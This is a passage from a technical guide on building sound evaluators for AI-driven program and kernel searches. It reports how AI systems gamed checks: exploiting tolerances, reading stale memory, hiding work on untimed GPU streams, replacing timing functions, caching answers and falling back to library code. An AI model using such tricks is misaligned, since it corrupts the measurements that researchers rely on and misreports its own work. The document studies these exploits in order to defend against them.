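In the earlier example with five circles, the middle circle is centred at (0.5, 0.5), and one of the corner circles is centred at (0.25, 0.25) with a radius of 0.25. The squared distance between their centres is 0.125. With a middle radius of 0.1035, the square of the summed radii is 0.12496225, which is smaller, so the packing is valid. With a middle radius of 0.1036, it is 0.12503296, so the circles overlap. These values are exact, so the check needs no tolerance for rounding error.

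A researcher can also keep the tolerance during the search and remove it at the end. If the check allowed errors of up to ε in every constraint, subtracting ε from each radius makes any accepted packing valid and lowers the sum of the 26 radii by 26ε. If the reduced sum still beats the previous record, the packing is a valid new record.

Tolerances do more damage when a problem requires exact equality. Terence Tao, a co-author of the AlphaEvolve study, gave an example in a November 2025 blog post (copied on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*). The researchers wanted polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Their first evaluator accepted approximately equal distances, and AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding inputs that exploited this sort of leniency.

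One could cheat by placing four vertices in a tiny clump at one end and four in a clump at the other. Each vertex is then nearly the same distance from all four in the other clump, so the check passes if the clumps are small enough. Reducing the tolerance only means the clumps have to be smaller.

### Constraints that cover infinitely many cases

Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in problems with constraints that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive at every point. An evaluator can check only a finite number of points, so a candidate can violate the constraint between them.

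Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) equals zero at all eleven points and is negative everywhere else, so it passes. Testing a thousand points would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster and equals zero at all thousand.

A sound check needs some information about the function between the tested points. If its slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart, the function can drop by at most Lh/2 between a tested point and the middle of the gap. Requiring a value of at least Lh/2 at every tested point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. With a maximum slope of 2 and points 0.1 apart, every tested value has to be at least 0.1. The check accepts no invalid functions, though it rejects some valid ones that come close to zero.

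Georgiev and colleagues accepted similar trade-offs elsewhere. In one problem, the goal was to arrange points and lines so that as many points as possible lie on lines. Deciding whether a point lies exactly on a line needs unlimited precision, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions. Some arrangements are impossible under this restriction, so the search could not find them. In another problem, about points that form convex polygons, they rejected any arrangement in which two points were too close together or three points formed too small a triangle. This ruled out clumps but also some legitimate arrangements.

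A cautious check can still support a new result, as it did for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around a corner. In a three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve proposed a path through a corridor with two turns, and the evaluator calculated the largest sofa that could follow it. Because standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, the researchers divided the space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, which is below their best estimate of 1.84 but above the estimated volumes of the two sofas that mathematicians had proposed earlier, 1.74 and 1.77.

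Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, applied the same principle to a problem with about seven million adjustable numbers. Any set of numbers that satisfied the constraints gave a valid upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication, and the best set gave 2.371177, an improvement of only 0.000162. One quantity in the constraints had no exact formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound, which could make their result look worse but never better. They then rechecked the solution with exact fractions, and wherever they had to round, they rounded in the direction that could only worsen their result. OpenAI proved a tighter bound of 9/4 in October 2026, as Maier describes, but the method suits any search whose gains are small.

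### What each kind of check guarantees

Running a candidate on sample inputs shows whether it works on those inputs. This kind of check takes the least effort, and it is the usual one for many programs, including most GPU kernels. Passing a few dozen tests is good evidence that a program works on other inputs if a person wrote it to solve the general problem, but much weaker evidence if a search chose it because it passed those tests.

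Researchers learned this well before language models could write programs. GenProg, a system from 2009, fixed bugs by evolving changes to a program until it passed a set of tests, and in 2012 its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in real software. Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined these fixes in 2015, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, and found correct fixes for only two of the bugs.

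Most of the reported fixes did not produce the right output on the tests that the search had used. The scripts that ran the tests had mistakes, and some checked only whether the program had exited normally. The great majority of the fixes amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct fixes as GenProg. Better scripts would have caught the fixes that failed the tests, but only more or better tests could catch those that passed by removing an untested feature.

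Exact arithmetic gives a much stronger guarantee when the answer is a finite object, such as a packing, and sometimes it can even prove a method correct for infinitely many cases. AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications has to work for every pair of matrices, which can be proved by expanding the method algebraically but not by testing random examples. The two matrices and their product have 16 entries each, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients to check, each with a required value of zero or one. If all of them are right, the method works for all matrices. A very slightly wrong method might pass thousands of random tests within a tolerance, but it would fail this check.

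An equivalence check establishes that a candidate gives the same output as a trusted program for every possible input. For some restricted kinds of program, this takes few tests. A sorting network, for example, is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two positions in a list and swap the items if they are out of order. By a classic theorem, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers, so 256 tests are enough to prove that a network for eight items is correct. No such shortcut exists for arbitrary database queries, because no program can decide equivalence for every pair of them.

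Equivalence checks also treat any bug in the trusted program as correct behaviour, and they suit only problems with a single right answer. A better transaction scheduler should return a different order from the old one, so comparing the two outputs would reject the programs that the search is meant to find. For such problems, the check must instead test whether the output satisfies the constraints.

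A machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many cases without any of these restrictions, but it is harder to obtain. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on the Kakeya problem in finite fields. The problem asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space where the coordinates wrap around at a prime number p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Another AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof that the constructed set has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points in the space, which a program can confirm by counting. The researchers gained some confidence in the formula by comparing it with actual counts for several primes. AlphaProof then turned the proof into one that Lean could check.

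The strongest check available may differ between two versions of the same problem. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The formula for the size was only approximate, so the researchers couldn't compare it with exact counts. They had to check the proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

Even a machine-checked proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Someone could prove in Lean that AdaEvolve's transaction scheduler always returns a list without repeats, but the program would still be useless because it schedules only one transaction out of a hundred. For this reason, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which describes several AlphaEvolve experiments, lists designing a score that reflects the intended mathematics as part of the mathematician's own work, along with interpreting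 and proving the results.

### Testing the check before the search

A check is itself a program, and an hour spent trying to fool it can save a whole search. Most of the flaws described here would have come to light if someone had fed the evaluator a few deliberately bad outputs: an empty list, a single item, one item repeated to the right length, or the correct answer with one element missing. None of these requires a language model or any guess about what a search might find. (They don't protect against candidates that alter or read the scoring code, which requires keeping the two apart.)

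Scoring an answer known to be right can also expose evaluator errors. If the evaluator rejects it, the check is too strict. If a worse answer outscores it, as on the signal task, the scoring formula is wrong. A perfect score is also a reason to inspect the tests. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that some apparently perfect scores in AlphaEvolve runs came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring. Plotting the results made such cases easier to spot.

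Known answers can expose errors even in a check designed to give certainty. *Certified pandigital approximations of $\pi$, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $e$* (2026) looks for formulas that use a given set of digits to approximate constants such as π as closely as possible. One program searched for good formulas, and a separate program, the certifier, was supposed to prove which formula was best. For one set of nine digits, the certifier's "best" formula was worse than one the search had already found, which is impossible if both programs are right. The certifier's code lacked an absolute value, so it had discarded every case in which a certain sum was negative, about 10% of the total. This was a false reject, and without the independent search nobody would have had reason to doubt the certificate. The correction required recomputing the whole set of results.

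## Measuring speed without being misled

After a candidate passes the validity check, the evaluator scores it, and on many performance problems it does this by measuring running time. Some of the best-known false discoveries in this field are false speedups, even though speed seems like the most objective score. The best-documented false speedups involve GPU kernels.

### How evaluators test a kernel

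Most research on AI-written kernels uses KernelBench, a Stanford collection of 250 tasks. Each task contains a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The model has to write a faster replacement in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Level 1 has 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and level 3 has 50 complete neural networks.

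*CudaForge* (2025) describes the usual test. The evaluator compiles the kernel, runs it and the reference on the same inputs, and compares the outputs. If the outputs match, it times both programs and calculates the speedup, which is the reference's time divided by the kernel's.

Every part of a speed test can go wrong. A kernel's output can match the reference output even though the kernel calculated nothing, the timer can stop before the work does, and a slow reference can make an ordinary kernel look exceptionally fast.

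### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a search loop for kernels. The company claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The typical speedups in the accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), were far lower, with a median of 1.34 across all 250 tasks. The paper's summary gives a median of 1.52, but that covers only the 186 tasks where the kernel at least matched PyTorch.

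Outside users soon timed the kernels and found that one Sakana had advertised as 150 times faster was about three times slower than PyTorch. A Twitter user called main_horse helped the company find a flaw in how its evaluator handled memory.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) explains the same kind of flaw in KernelBench's own evaluator, which ran the reference immediately before the kernel. The kernel's output then went into the block of memory that still held the reference's answer. If the correct output is a million numbers and a kernel calculates only the first thousand, the other 999,000 are already there, so the comparison finds no errors. A kernel that does nothing can pass in the same way, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the group behind the benchmark, lists such kernels among the common cheats.

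Sakana later acknowledged a wider problem than it had first described. In its paper, dated 20 February, it wrote that the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases". In a statement that Halfacree added to his article on 24 February, the company referred to "a number of cases", admitted that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, and apologised. Clark, in *Import AI 401*, a newsletter on AI research, described the system as having marked its own work.

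According to the paper, the researchers had tested their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial or exploitative code. They had also used KernelBench's tasks unchanged to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, although METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already filtered out a batch of flawed tasks. (The wish for comparable scores also kept the faulty transaction-scheduling check in use.)

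Baronio and colleagues fixed the memory flaw by running the kernel before the reference. Filling the output memory with an impossible value before the kernel runs would also work. If the evaluator repeats the test, changing the order is not enough, because the reference's answer from the first trial may still be in memory during the second. New random inputs for each trial make that old answer wrong, unless the task has nearly the same answer for every input.

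### Tasks that are too easy to speed up

Some KernelBench tasks had the same answer for every input. Sakana's researchers give an example in a later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The task starts with a computationally intensive operation called a 3D convolution, averages the results down to one number at each position, and applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax always turns a list of one number into exactly 1, so the output is constant.

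A kernel that just wrote this constant as its output ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. Someone skimming the code could mistake it for a complete solution, although a comment near the end reveals the trick.

A 51-fold speedup in the same paper is real, but it mainly reflects an inefficient reference. The task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference fills in all the zeros and multiplies the two matrices in full, but it is enough to multiply each row of the second matrix by one number. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes 17 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. The kernel is correct, but most programmers who knew the matrix was diagonal would have written it that way.

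The researchers ran an improved version of their search on the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. Their lists name 88 such tasks, so if both figures are plain averages, the speedup on the excluded tasks averaged about 5.2.

Cheating doesn't explain all of the difference. Of the 88 tasks, 74 were excluded at least partly because a language model had judged the reference inefficient or redundant, and beating an inefficient reference isn't an exploit. Still, 1.49 is the better guide to how much the search would speed up code that is already reasonable.

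Sakana's stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and initial settings, and also covers the backward pass, the extra calculation a network needs during training. The best speedups were about 2.5x for forward passes and smaller for backward passes. Some speedups depended on the input size used in the search. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on other sizes, while one for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

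KernelBench's developers repaired flawed tasks where they could and replaced the rest. They kept some redundant operations because real programs contain them. They also added a tool that draws test inputs from several distributions, since a kernel can be correct on bell-curve inputs centred on zero and wrong on others. The tasks still use the bell curve by default, so researchers have to switch the tool on.

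Testing on more inputs also helps. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked each kernel on 1,000 random inputs because they found the usual five insufficient. But no number of inputs helps if the correct outputs are too small relative to the error the check allows. For example, if they all lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and the check allows errors of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will always pass.

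### Kernels that leave the work to PyTorch

A kernel can also produce the right output because PyTorch is still doing the computation. Baronio and colleagues trained language models to write kernels, rewarding each correct kernel with 0.3 plus its speedup. An early, small model often copied the PyTorch reference code. In other cases it wrote a broken kernel with code that switched to PyTorch if the kernel failed.

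Training favoured these programs, even though they are no faster than PyTorch, because a copy of the reference earns a reward of 1.3 and a failed kernel earns nothing. A model that rarely writes a working kernel therefore learns mostly from its copies. A stronger model copied less, but on level 2 tasks it sometimes rewrote only the operations that take little compute and left the convolution, the one worth speeding up, to PyTorch.

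The researchers then gave zero to any answer that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions or the programming keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`. This crude rule rejects some harmless code, and a kernel could still call another library, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, to do the same job. With the rule in place, the final model averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed on 100 new tasks, counting the fastest correct kernel from 16 attempts of eight rounds each. Across all attempts, it averaged 0.40 times PyTorch's speed, with failures counted as zero.

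A library call invalidates a test of whether a model can write kernels, but it isn't a fault if someone only wants a faster program.

### Work that the timer misses

A program gives a GPU work by putting operations into a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for them to finish. To time a kernel, KernelBench placed one marker in the main stream before the kernel and another after it, and measured the time between them.

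Now suppose a kernel opens a second stream and runs its work there. The main stream has almost nothing to do, so the second marker follows the first almost immediately. If the real work takes five milliseconds and the markers are 0.1 milliseconds apart, the kernel seems 50 times faster than a reference that also takes five milliseconds.

Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs from an early version of their model ran work on GPU streams that the timer didn't wait for, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18×. They changed the timer to wait for all of a program's streams before recording the end time. The final model's average speedup was 3.12× and its median was 1.42×, but they also added other safeguards during training, so the better timer may not explain the whole drop. Making the timer wait for the entire GPU is safer still, because the evaluator then doesn't need to keep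 track of which streams a program has opened.

Even the corrected average is a poor summary, because two kernels account for 24% of the average over 250 tasks. The fastest level 1 kernel had a speedup of 65.8, and the fastest level 2 kernel had a speedup of 120. The measured speedup also depends on the reference program. PyTorch programs run faster if they use CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay it with less overhead. When the references used CUDA graphs, the median speedup fell to 1.20, and only 147 of 229 kernels were more than 1% faster than their references.

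CUDA graphs can also produce misleading timings. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program whose kernel ran on a stream that the recorder wasn't following. The kernel ran during recording, so its output passed the check. But the recording was empty, so the replays that the evaluator timed did nothing. An engineer could easily make the same mistake by accident. An evaluator can catch it by erasing the output before each timed run and checking the output afterward.

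A timer can also include the time it takes to start a kernel, which can hide improvements to the calculation when the kernel does little work. If starting takes ten microseconds and the calculation takes three, halving the calculation time gives a speedup of only 1.13 times. Dozens of KernelBench tasks ran in microseconds, so the developers enlarged the inputs until most took between one and 15 milliseconds. One very simple operation went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. Larger inputs make the calculation easier to measure, but somebody whose real workload consists of tiny kernels should measure the starting time too, because it affects how fast that workload runs.

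### Comparing a speedup with the hardware's limit

A GPU can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second. Dividing the calculations and data a task requires by these two rates gives two minimum times, and no kernel for that task can finish in less than the longer one.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence works this out for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU:

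- Calculation: about 137 billion operations at 990 trillion per second takes 0.138 milliseconds.
- Data: reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second.

If the timer shows less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong. A time just above that limit is also suspicious, because real kernels rarely use the hardware perfectly.

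The limit also shows how much improvement is possible. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for calculating such limits automatically, compares them with PyTorch's times on KernelBench. On average, PyTorch took 4.3 times the minimum on level 1 tasks, which are single operations, 21.6 times on level 2 and 54.6 times on level 3. Sakana's claim of 10 to 100 times speedups on common operations should have looked doubtful from the start. The possible speedup varies between tasks and GPUs, but a typical gain of that size on single operations isn't physically possible.

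The test is much weaker for complicated programs. On a typical level 3 task, a false tenfold speedup would still be well within the limit.

A kernel can also beat the calculated limit legitimately, because the calculation assumes a particular method. The diagonal-matrix kernel would beat a limit based on the full multiplication. For ordinary matrices, one round of Strassen's method replaces eight half-size multiplications with seven, which would lower the limit from 0.138 milliseconds to about 0.121 if the extra additions took no time. Lin and colleagues sensibly treat a time below the limit as a reason to check both the kernel and the limit.

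Their benchmark, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, builds the limit into the score. SOL-ExecBench (SOL stands for "speed of light") has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models, and it runs on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. If T is the kernel's time, B the baseline's time and L the limit, the score is

(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. When NVIDIA's own AI agents tried all the problems, their median score against PyTorch was 0.732, so a typical kernel closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. This score is more informative than a speedup, because a kernel can be ten times faster than a poor reference and still take ten times as long as the hardware limit.

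The agents also tried to get around the test. NVIDIA's safeguards flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The table shows the most common methods.

| What the program did | Share of submissions | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task specified | 6.4% | Smaller permitted errors |
| Replaced the timing functions | 3.3% | A check that the original functions are still in place |
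| Moved work to a stream that the timer didn't cover | 2.5% | A ban on extra streams |
| Stored the answer and returned it in later runs | 1.6% | Fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses |

The 14.5% includes only programs the safeguards flagged, so the true share could be higher, or lower if some of those programs were legitimate. Some safeguards also put legitimate programs at a disadvantage. The ban on using several streams rules out a normal way to speed up a program, which Lin and colleagues accept because large language-model kernels gain little from extra streams. Lower precision is harder to judge, since some tasks don't need all the digits. The benchmark allows it if the inputs and outputs keep their required format and the errors stay within strict bounds.

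### A timing procedure

The published methods combine into a procedure that suits most kernels:

1. Reserve a GPU for the test and fix its clock speed. Lin and colleagues set theirs to 1,500 MHz, because a GPU otherwise changes speed as it heats up or reaches its power limit.
2. Run both programs several times without timing them, so that one-off start-up costs don't count. SOL-ExecBench uses ten of these warm-up runs.
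3. Before each timed run, clear the GPU's cache (the fast memory that holds recently used data) and supply fresh inputs. SOL-ExecBench clears the cache by overwriting 256 megabytes.
4. Wait until the whole GPU is idle before starting the timer, and again before stopping it.
5. Run the kernel and the reference in pairs, choosing at random which goes first.
6. Repeat this many times, and report the median speedup and how much the results vary.
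7. Compare the kernel's time with the hardware's limit.

Random order matters because earlier runs affect later ones. Suppose two identical programs each take 1.10 milliseconds when they run first and 1.00 when they run second. If the reference always goes first, the other program seems 10% faster. In random order, the difference averages out.

During training, Li and colleagues timed each kernel for 30 minutes, which gave between tens of thousands and a million pairs of runs. They divided the results into seven groups, took the median of the seven group averages, and discarded the measurement if the groups differed too much. They still saw occasional false speedups, so if a kernel appeared more than three times faster than the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous record, they timed it again on a second GPU and required the result to match within 10%.

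Timing 1,000 candidates for 30 minutes each would take 500 GPU-hours. SOL-ExecBench times each workload 150 times, which takes about 0.15 seconds of running time for a one-millisecond kernel. A search can use short measurements for every candidate and long ones for only the most promising candidates. The final figure should come from new timings, because a kernel chosen for the best of many noisy timings looks faster than it is.

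Two of these steps make results more repeatable but less representative of real use. Clearing the cache can make a kernel look slower than it would be in a working program, where the previous operation has often just left its output in the cache. Fixing the processor's clock at a low speed slows calculation more than data movement, which can change the ranking of two kernels. Someone who plans to install the winner should also time it inside the full program, on the GPU it will run on. The kernels that Li and colleagues optimised for the A100 GPU had a median speedup of 1.42 on that card but only 1.18 on a consumer card, the RTX 3090.

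### Noise in other kinds of evaluation

Random variation causes similar trouble on problems that don't involve GPUs. In the Berkeley group's congestion-control task, random start times change a rule's score from run to run, and GEPA rejected 89–97% of proposals at their first comparison with the parent.

Those rejections may have kept GEPA from improving on the human-designed rule. Cheng and colleagues report that all three of GEPA's runs with GPT-5 ended with a score of 68.97, exactly that of the human-designed rule, so GEPA apparently accepted no improvement in 300 iterations. OpenEvolve, which has no such entry test, found better rules with the same model, averaging 92.24.

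ShinkaEvolve averaged 89.50 on this task, with a standard deviation of 18.73 across three runs with identical settings. The average therefore has a standard error of about 11 points, so its 2.7-point deficit against OpenEvolve is too small to show that OpenEvolve is better. Some of the variation probably comes from the search rather than the simulator, since two searches with the same settings write different programs.

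Cheng and colleagues recommend a deterministic score, one that is the same every time. The simplest way is to fix the random start times, but then the search may find a rule that suits only those times. It is better to compare the parent's and child's averages over the same ten sets of start times, so that differences in luck largely cancel out, and to keep other sets for the final test.

*LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes a search for factory scheduling rules that scores each rule by its average result over several simulations. A new rule replaces the current best only if its average is higher than the best rule's recorded average. Averaging reduces noise, but a rule with a lucky average can still keep better rules from replacing it unless someone runs it again.

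Repeating a test even a few times can noticeably change the scores. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for ways of combining small language models to write code. When the researchers replaced single runs with averages of five, the scores fell by 5–7%. The system that did best on retesting did not come from the run with the highest score during the search.

Time limits add noise that is easy to overlook. In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026), a program failed if it took more than 60 seconds. A program that normally takes 59 seconds can pass on a quiet machine but fail on a busy one, and if it fails, the search treats it as worthless. The effect was probably small in those experiments, because only 0.1% of the 19,653 programs in one set failed for any reason. It would matter more in a search that favours slow, thorough programs. Rerunning any program that finishes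 near the limit, or just misses it, removes most of the problem.

Repeating a timing doesn't help when an irrelevant setting affects every run in the same way. In 2009, Mytkowicz, Diwan, Hauswirth and Sweeney showed that a program's speed can depend on the total size of the computer's environment variables, short text settings that the program may never use. Their size shifts the position of the program's data in memory. The order in which the build software joins the program's files can have a similar effect. For some programs, these details determined whether a compiler optimisation seemed to speed them up or slow them down. A thousand timings on one unchanged machine would give a precise answer that might be wrong on another, so it helps to time the finalists under several settings.

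## Choosing workloads, simulators and objectives

Even if an evaluator has no bugs and times every program accurately, the search can still produce a program that nobody should use. The workloads may differ from those the program will handle in practice, the simulator may leave out something important, or the score may reward something the researcher doesn't want. Debugging won't reveal these problems, because the evaluator's code does what its author intended.

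### Workloads that are too narrow

In the Can't Be Late task, a program decides when a job with a deadline should run on spot machines, which are spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can disappear at any moment. Each move to a new machine requires setup time, so the best rule depends on how long the spot machines last. If they usually last for hours, a job should take one as soon as it appears. But if they usually vanish after ten minutes and setup takes six, a job that follows this rule spends most of its paid time on setup. If the evaluator tested programs only on long-lasting machines, the scores would not steer the search away from this rule.

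Cheng and colleagues scored candidates by replaying recordings of spot availability from different regions and kinds of hardware. The search received feedback on 30% of the recordings, and the final results cover the full set, apparently including that 30%. The reported saving therefore mixes recordings the search had used with ones it had not. For example, a rule that saved 6% overall but 10% on the recordings used in the search would have saved 4.3% on the rest. Reporting the other 70% separately would have shown the saving on unseen recordings with no extra testing.

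The winning rule keeps a history of availability, calculates how long spot machines have typically lasted, and adjusts how long it waits for one. Because it adapts to measured conditions, it will probably carry over to a new region better than a rule with thresholds tuned to old recordings.

In their advice on overfitting, the researchers write that evaluating on a single availability pattern made results worse on unseen workloads, and that more varied recordings reduced the problem. The appendix they cite describes a different experiment. They set aside 70% of the recordings for testing, then compared a search that used all the remaining recordings with one that used only 3% of them. The results look similar, and the evolved rule and the two human-designed ones rank in the same order in both. The claim about a single pattern is plausible, but this experiment doesn't support it. If anything,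 it suggests that a small sample was enough for this task.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much feedback to give the model. When the evaluator returned only the overall cost, the search cut costs by 7.7%. Adding details of the five worst scenarios raised this to 13.0%, but a full breakdown for every recording gave only 10.2%. They conclude that too much detail leads to overfitting. This is plausible, since extra detail tells the model more about particular recordings, but a long report might also make the useful facts harder to find. Overfitting would produce a larger saving on the recordings used for feedback than on the others, but they don't report the two separately. The gap between 13.0% and 10.2% could also be luck. In their main experiments on this task, costs were around 100, and the standard deviation between runs with identical settings was as high as 5.

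Among the Berkeley tasks, the multi-region version of Can't Be Late has 106 recordings, Cloudcast has ten network configurations, transaction scheduling has five traces and congestion control has one. But the number of workloads alone is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) searched for algorithms that reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from its distribution today. They scored every candidate on one simulated universe, kept 99 others for testing and found no sign of overfitting. One simulation was probably enough because it follows 134 million particles, while the evolved algorithms had only about ten adjustable numbers. One night's record of six jobs contains far less information. However, all 100 simulations assume the same physics, so the test can't show how well the algorithms would do if the real universe differs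 from the simulated ones.

### Searching for the workload that breaks a rule

Recorded workloads cover only what has already happened, but a researcher can also search for inputs on which a rule does badly. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2024) present a tool for this, MetaOpt, in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*. The user describes the rule and a better but slower method mathematically, and a solver looks for the input with the largest performance gap between them. The researchers found that a traffic-routing rule in production use could need 30% more network capacity than the best possible routing. The bad inputs had a pattern, and changing the rule to handle it made the gap 12.5 times smaller.

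The company that assigns six nightly jobs to two machines could do the same thing by hand. One of its candidate rules always sends the first, fourth and fifth jobs to the same machine. If jobs can take anywhere from 30 to 70 minutes, an adversary can make those three jobs 70 minutes long and the others 30, so that the rule takes 210 minutes when the best schedule takes 160. The original alternating rule also takes 210 minutes when the first, third and fifth jobs are the long ones. A rule that goes through the jobs from longest to shortest, giving each to the machine with less work so far, takes only 160 minutes in both cases. Ronald Graham proved in 1969 that with two machines, this rule never takes more than 7/6 of the best possible time.

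An adversarial workload may never occur in practice, and a rule designed for the worst case can do worse on ordinary workloads. It therefore makes sense to allow only realistic adversarial workloads and to use them alongside the recorded ones. MetaOpt also needs a mathematical description of the rule, which would be hard to write for an evolved program of several hundred lines. A simpler substitute is a second search that changes the workload at random and keeps the changes that widen the gap. Once the main search has used these workloads, the final test needs new ones.

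### How accurate a simulator has to be

A simulator's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the behaviour that affects the score. Cheng and colleagues point out that the fidelity a search needs depends on the system and on which solutions the search can reach.

Their transaction simulator, for example, assumes that every operation takes one unit of time. This is reasonable if candidates differ only in how they order transactions and most delays come from transactions waiting for the same data. But if the search could also decide which data to keep in memory, good choices would score no better than bad ones, because reads from memory and disk take the same time in the simulator, while real memory is far faster. Similarly, a network simulator that treats each transfer as a steady flow can compare routes, but congestion control depends on short bursts of data filling a queue, so simulating it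 requires modeling individual packets. Letting the model edit more of a system can therefore make a previously adequate simulator inadequate.

Recorded data also can't change in response to what a candidate does. The Can't Be Late recordings show when spot machines were available in the past. They are a fair test for one customer's job, but if thousands of customers adopted the winning rule, they would compete for the same machines and change their availability.

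Simulators can also give a program information that it won't have in use. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) searched for an equalizer, a program that undoes the distortion of a radio signal. Their simulator gave every equalizer an exact description of the distortion, which a real receiver has to estimate. The human-designed equalizers had the same information, so the comparison was fair, but the ranking could change when equalizers have to use imperfect estimates.

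For a second task, a receiver, they ran the search on one standard model of how radio signals travel and tested the winner on two others, where it matched a neural network both times. This is good evidence that the winner did not overfit to the first model, but weaker evidence about how it would perform on real radio links, because all three models were simulated with similar settings.

The researchers warn that a search can overfit to channel models and to the hardware used for timing. Their equalizer ran 3.6 times as fast as the best competing program on one graphics processor and 3.5 times as fast on another, so this speedup carried over well. But compared with a slower standard method, it ran 66 times as fast on the first processor and 211 times as fast on the second.

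One suggested safeguard is a separate validation tool that would stop the search from refining algorithms that have begun to overfit. This would probably help, but the tool's results would then influence which candidates survive, so a long search could overfit to the tool as well.

### From cheap tests to expensive ones

Accurate evaluation can be extremely slow. According to *Janus*, simulating five seconds of traffic between 6,144 computers takes 11 to 27 hours, and testing a fast-charging scheme on a physical battery takes about four days. By comparison, an exact check of AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

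Cheng and colleagues recommend staged evaluation, which starts with a rough cost model and moves through increasingly detailed simulators to the real system. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates. A cost model that takes one second per candidate can score all of them in 17 minutes. The best 100 are then tested in a simulator for a minute each, and the best five on the real system for an hour each. This takes about seven hours in total, whereas testing every candidate on the real system would take six weeks.

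The saving comes with a risk of rejecting good programs. If the cost model ranks the best program 101st, the simulator never runs it. Running a small random sample of the rejected candidates through the later stages shows how often this happens. If some of them do well, the early stage should let more candidates through or use a better model.

A smaller version of the problem can also serve as a quick test, but it can mislead. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, searched for programs that solve the logic problem 3-SAT. They note that a solver that looks fast on about 100 variables may slow down badly on more than 1,000. They ran a quick test on every design first, then ran larger tests only on those that ranked well.

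### Evaluators that change during the search

A proxy built from past results tends to be most accurate for candidates similar to those already tested, and a search moves steadily away from them. In *Janus*, for example, researchers trained a model to predict the brightness of variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, then, without updating the model, searched for the variants with the highest predictions. The predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence of the chosen variants fell to about 2.9.

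Their solution, also called Janus, evolves fast evaluators alongside the candidates. A language model writes each evaluator as a program, using its knowledge of the subject. An evaluator for battery charging, for instance, might include the peak temperature. Janus adjusts the numbers in these programs to fit the results collected so far from slow evaluations, and it favours evaluators that pick out the best few candidates over those that are accurate on average. Several evaluators score each new candidate, and Janus gives more weight to those that have recently made good recommendations for similar programs.

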